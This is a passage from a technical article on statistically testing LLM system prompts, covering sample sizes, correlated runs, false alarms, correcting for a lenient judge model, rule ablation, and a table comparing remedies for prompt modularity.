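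The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

| Answers per version | Smallest difference that counts as significant | Chance of detecting a real 3-point drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.8 points | 10% |
| 500 | 3.9 points | 32% |
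| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 56% |
| 1,770 | 2.1 points | 80% |

With 100 answers from each version, the worse version would score at least as well as the old one in nearly three tests out of ten. A test this small is still useful for detecting large failures. It would detect a drop from 90% to 70% about 95% of the time.

Running both versions on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because only questions whose result changes count as evidence. If 4% of questions go from pass to fail and 1% go from fail to pass, about 430 questions are enough. If the figures are 9% and 6%, the net drop is still 3 points, but the test needs about 1,310 questions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits changed the result on 13 of 58 tasks, or 22%. With that much change in both directions, using the same questions would barely reduce the number needed.

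Repeated runs measure how reliably the model handles a given question, but they are no substitute for more questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then *r* runs of each of *m* questions are worth about

*mr* / [1 + (*r* − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Ten runs of 100 questions with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 182 answers, not 1,000. Anand and Chattaraj's results show what happens if an analyst ignores this. When they treated every answer as independent, their compiler seemed to harm Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*p* = 0.03). After they allowed for the fact that many answers shared one rewritten prompt, the evidence disappeared (*p* = 0.49).

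A suite that tests many rules also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent checks at the 5% level still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of showing at least one drop. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of answers needed from 1,770 to about 3,400. Rules that seldom apply, such as the travel-warning rule, still need questions written for them.

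#### When the grader is too generous

Few teams can read thousands of answers, so many use a judge model. If it wrongly fails a share *e* of good answers and wrongly passes a share *f* of bad ones, then

measured pass rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

measured drop = true drop × (1 − *e* − *f*)

A lenient judge raises the scores of both versions and shrinks the difference between them. GPT-4o's inflated grades in the tests by Harada and colleagues imply that it passed at least 56% of the answers that had broken one of ten instructions. If a judge passes half of the failing answers and makes no other errors, a fall from 90% to 87% looks like a fall from 95% to 93.5%, and detecting it takes about 3,800 answers per version instead of 1,770.

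A high rate of agreement with people doesn't rule this out. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Even the 95.6% agreement that Yang and colleagues measured would, at that pass rate, allow a judge to miss 44% of the failures. A team should have people grade a sample with plenty of bad answers, estimate *e* and *f* from it, and correct the score:

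*p* = (measured pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *e* − *f*)

#### Finding the line that causes a failure

Reading a prompt's rules in pairs, or asking a model to do so, can expose contradictions before any testing, but it won't reliably expose interference between rules that look compatible.

Anthropic found the harmful length limit in Claude Code by *ablation*, removing one line of the prompt at a time. Detecting small effects this way requires many answers. Testing the full prompt and seven versions, each missing one rule, takes about 14,200 answers at 1,770 per prompt.

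Lin and Liu suggest borrowing designs from software testing that cover many combinations in few versions. For seven rules, one such design also has eight versions. One version contains all the rules and the others contain three each, so that every rule is present in four versions and absent from four. For every pair of rules, some versions contain both, some only the first, some only the second and some neither. Each rule's effect is estimated from all the answers, so about 3,540 answers in total would be enough to detect a 3-point effect. However, the estimate for one rule also includes the combined effects of pairs of other rules, which can be large in prompts. A suspicious result therefore needs a follow-up test of the rules involved.

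### The remedies against the four tests of modularity

| Remedy | Isolation | Composition | Portability | Error reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markup, controlled language or compiled fragments | None inside the model | Can leave out one of two contradictory rules | Easier to copy and reformat; behaviour may still change | Missing files, undefined values and wrong types, but not conflicts of meaning |
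| Skills loaded on demand | Complete while the skill is absent | No help once two skills are loaded | Depends on whether each model picks the right skill | None if the model loads nothing |
| Separate calls | Within each call | Later calls can undo earlier work | Each call can use a different model, after testing | Possible if a program checks what passes between calls |
| Rules enforced by code | Complete for those rules | Can still conflict with what the model writes | Works with any model that supplies the right fields | Yes, for anything a program can check |
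| One-call rewrite | None; one edit can reword every rule | Better on weaker models, no reliable change on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Benefit varies by model | Written notes on the conflicts it finds |
| Requirement-aware optimisers | None | 4.8 points better on average, with one model | The team repeats the search for each model | Through the check on each requirement |
| Regression tests and ablation | Detect a failure without preventing it | Detect a failure in the combinations tested | Detect a failure after a change of model | Yes, if the drop is large enough for the sample |
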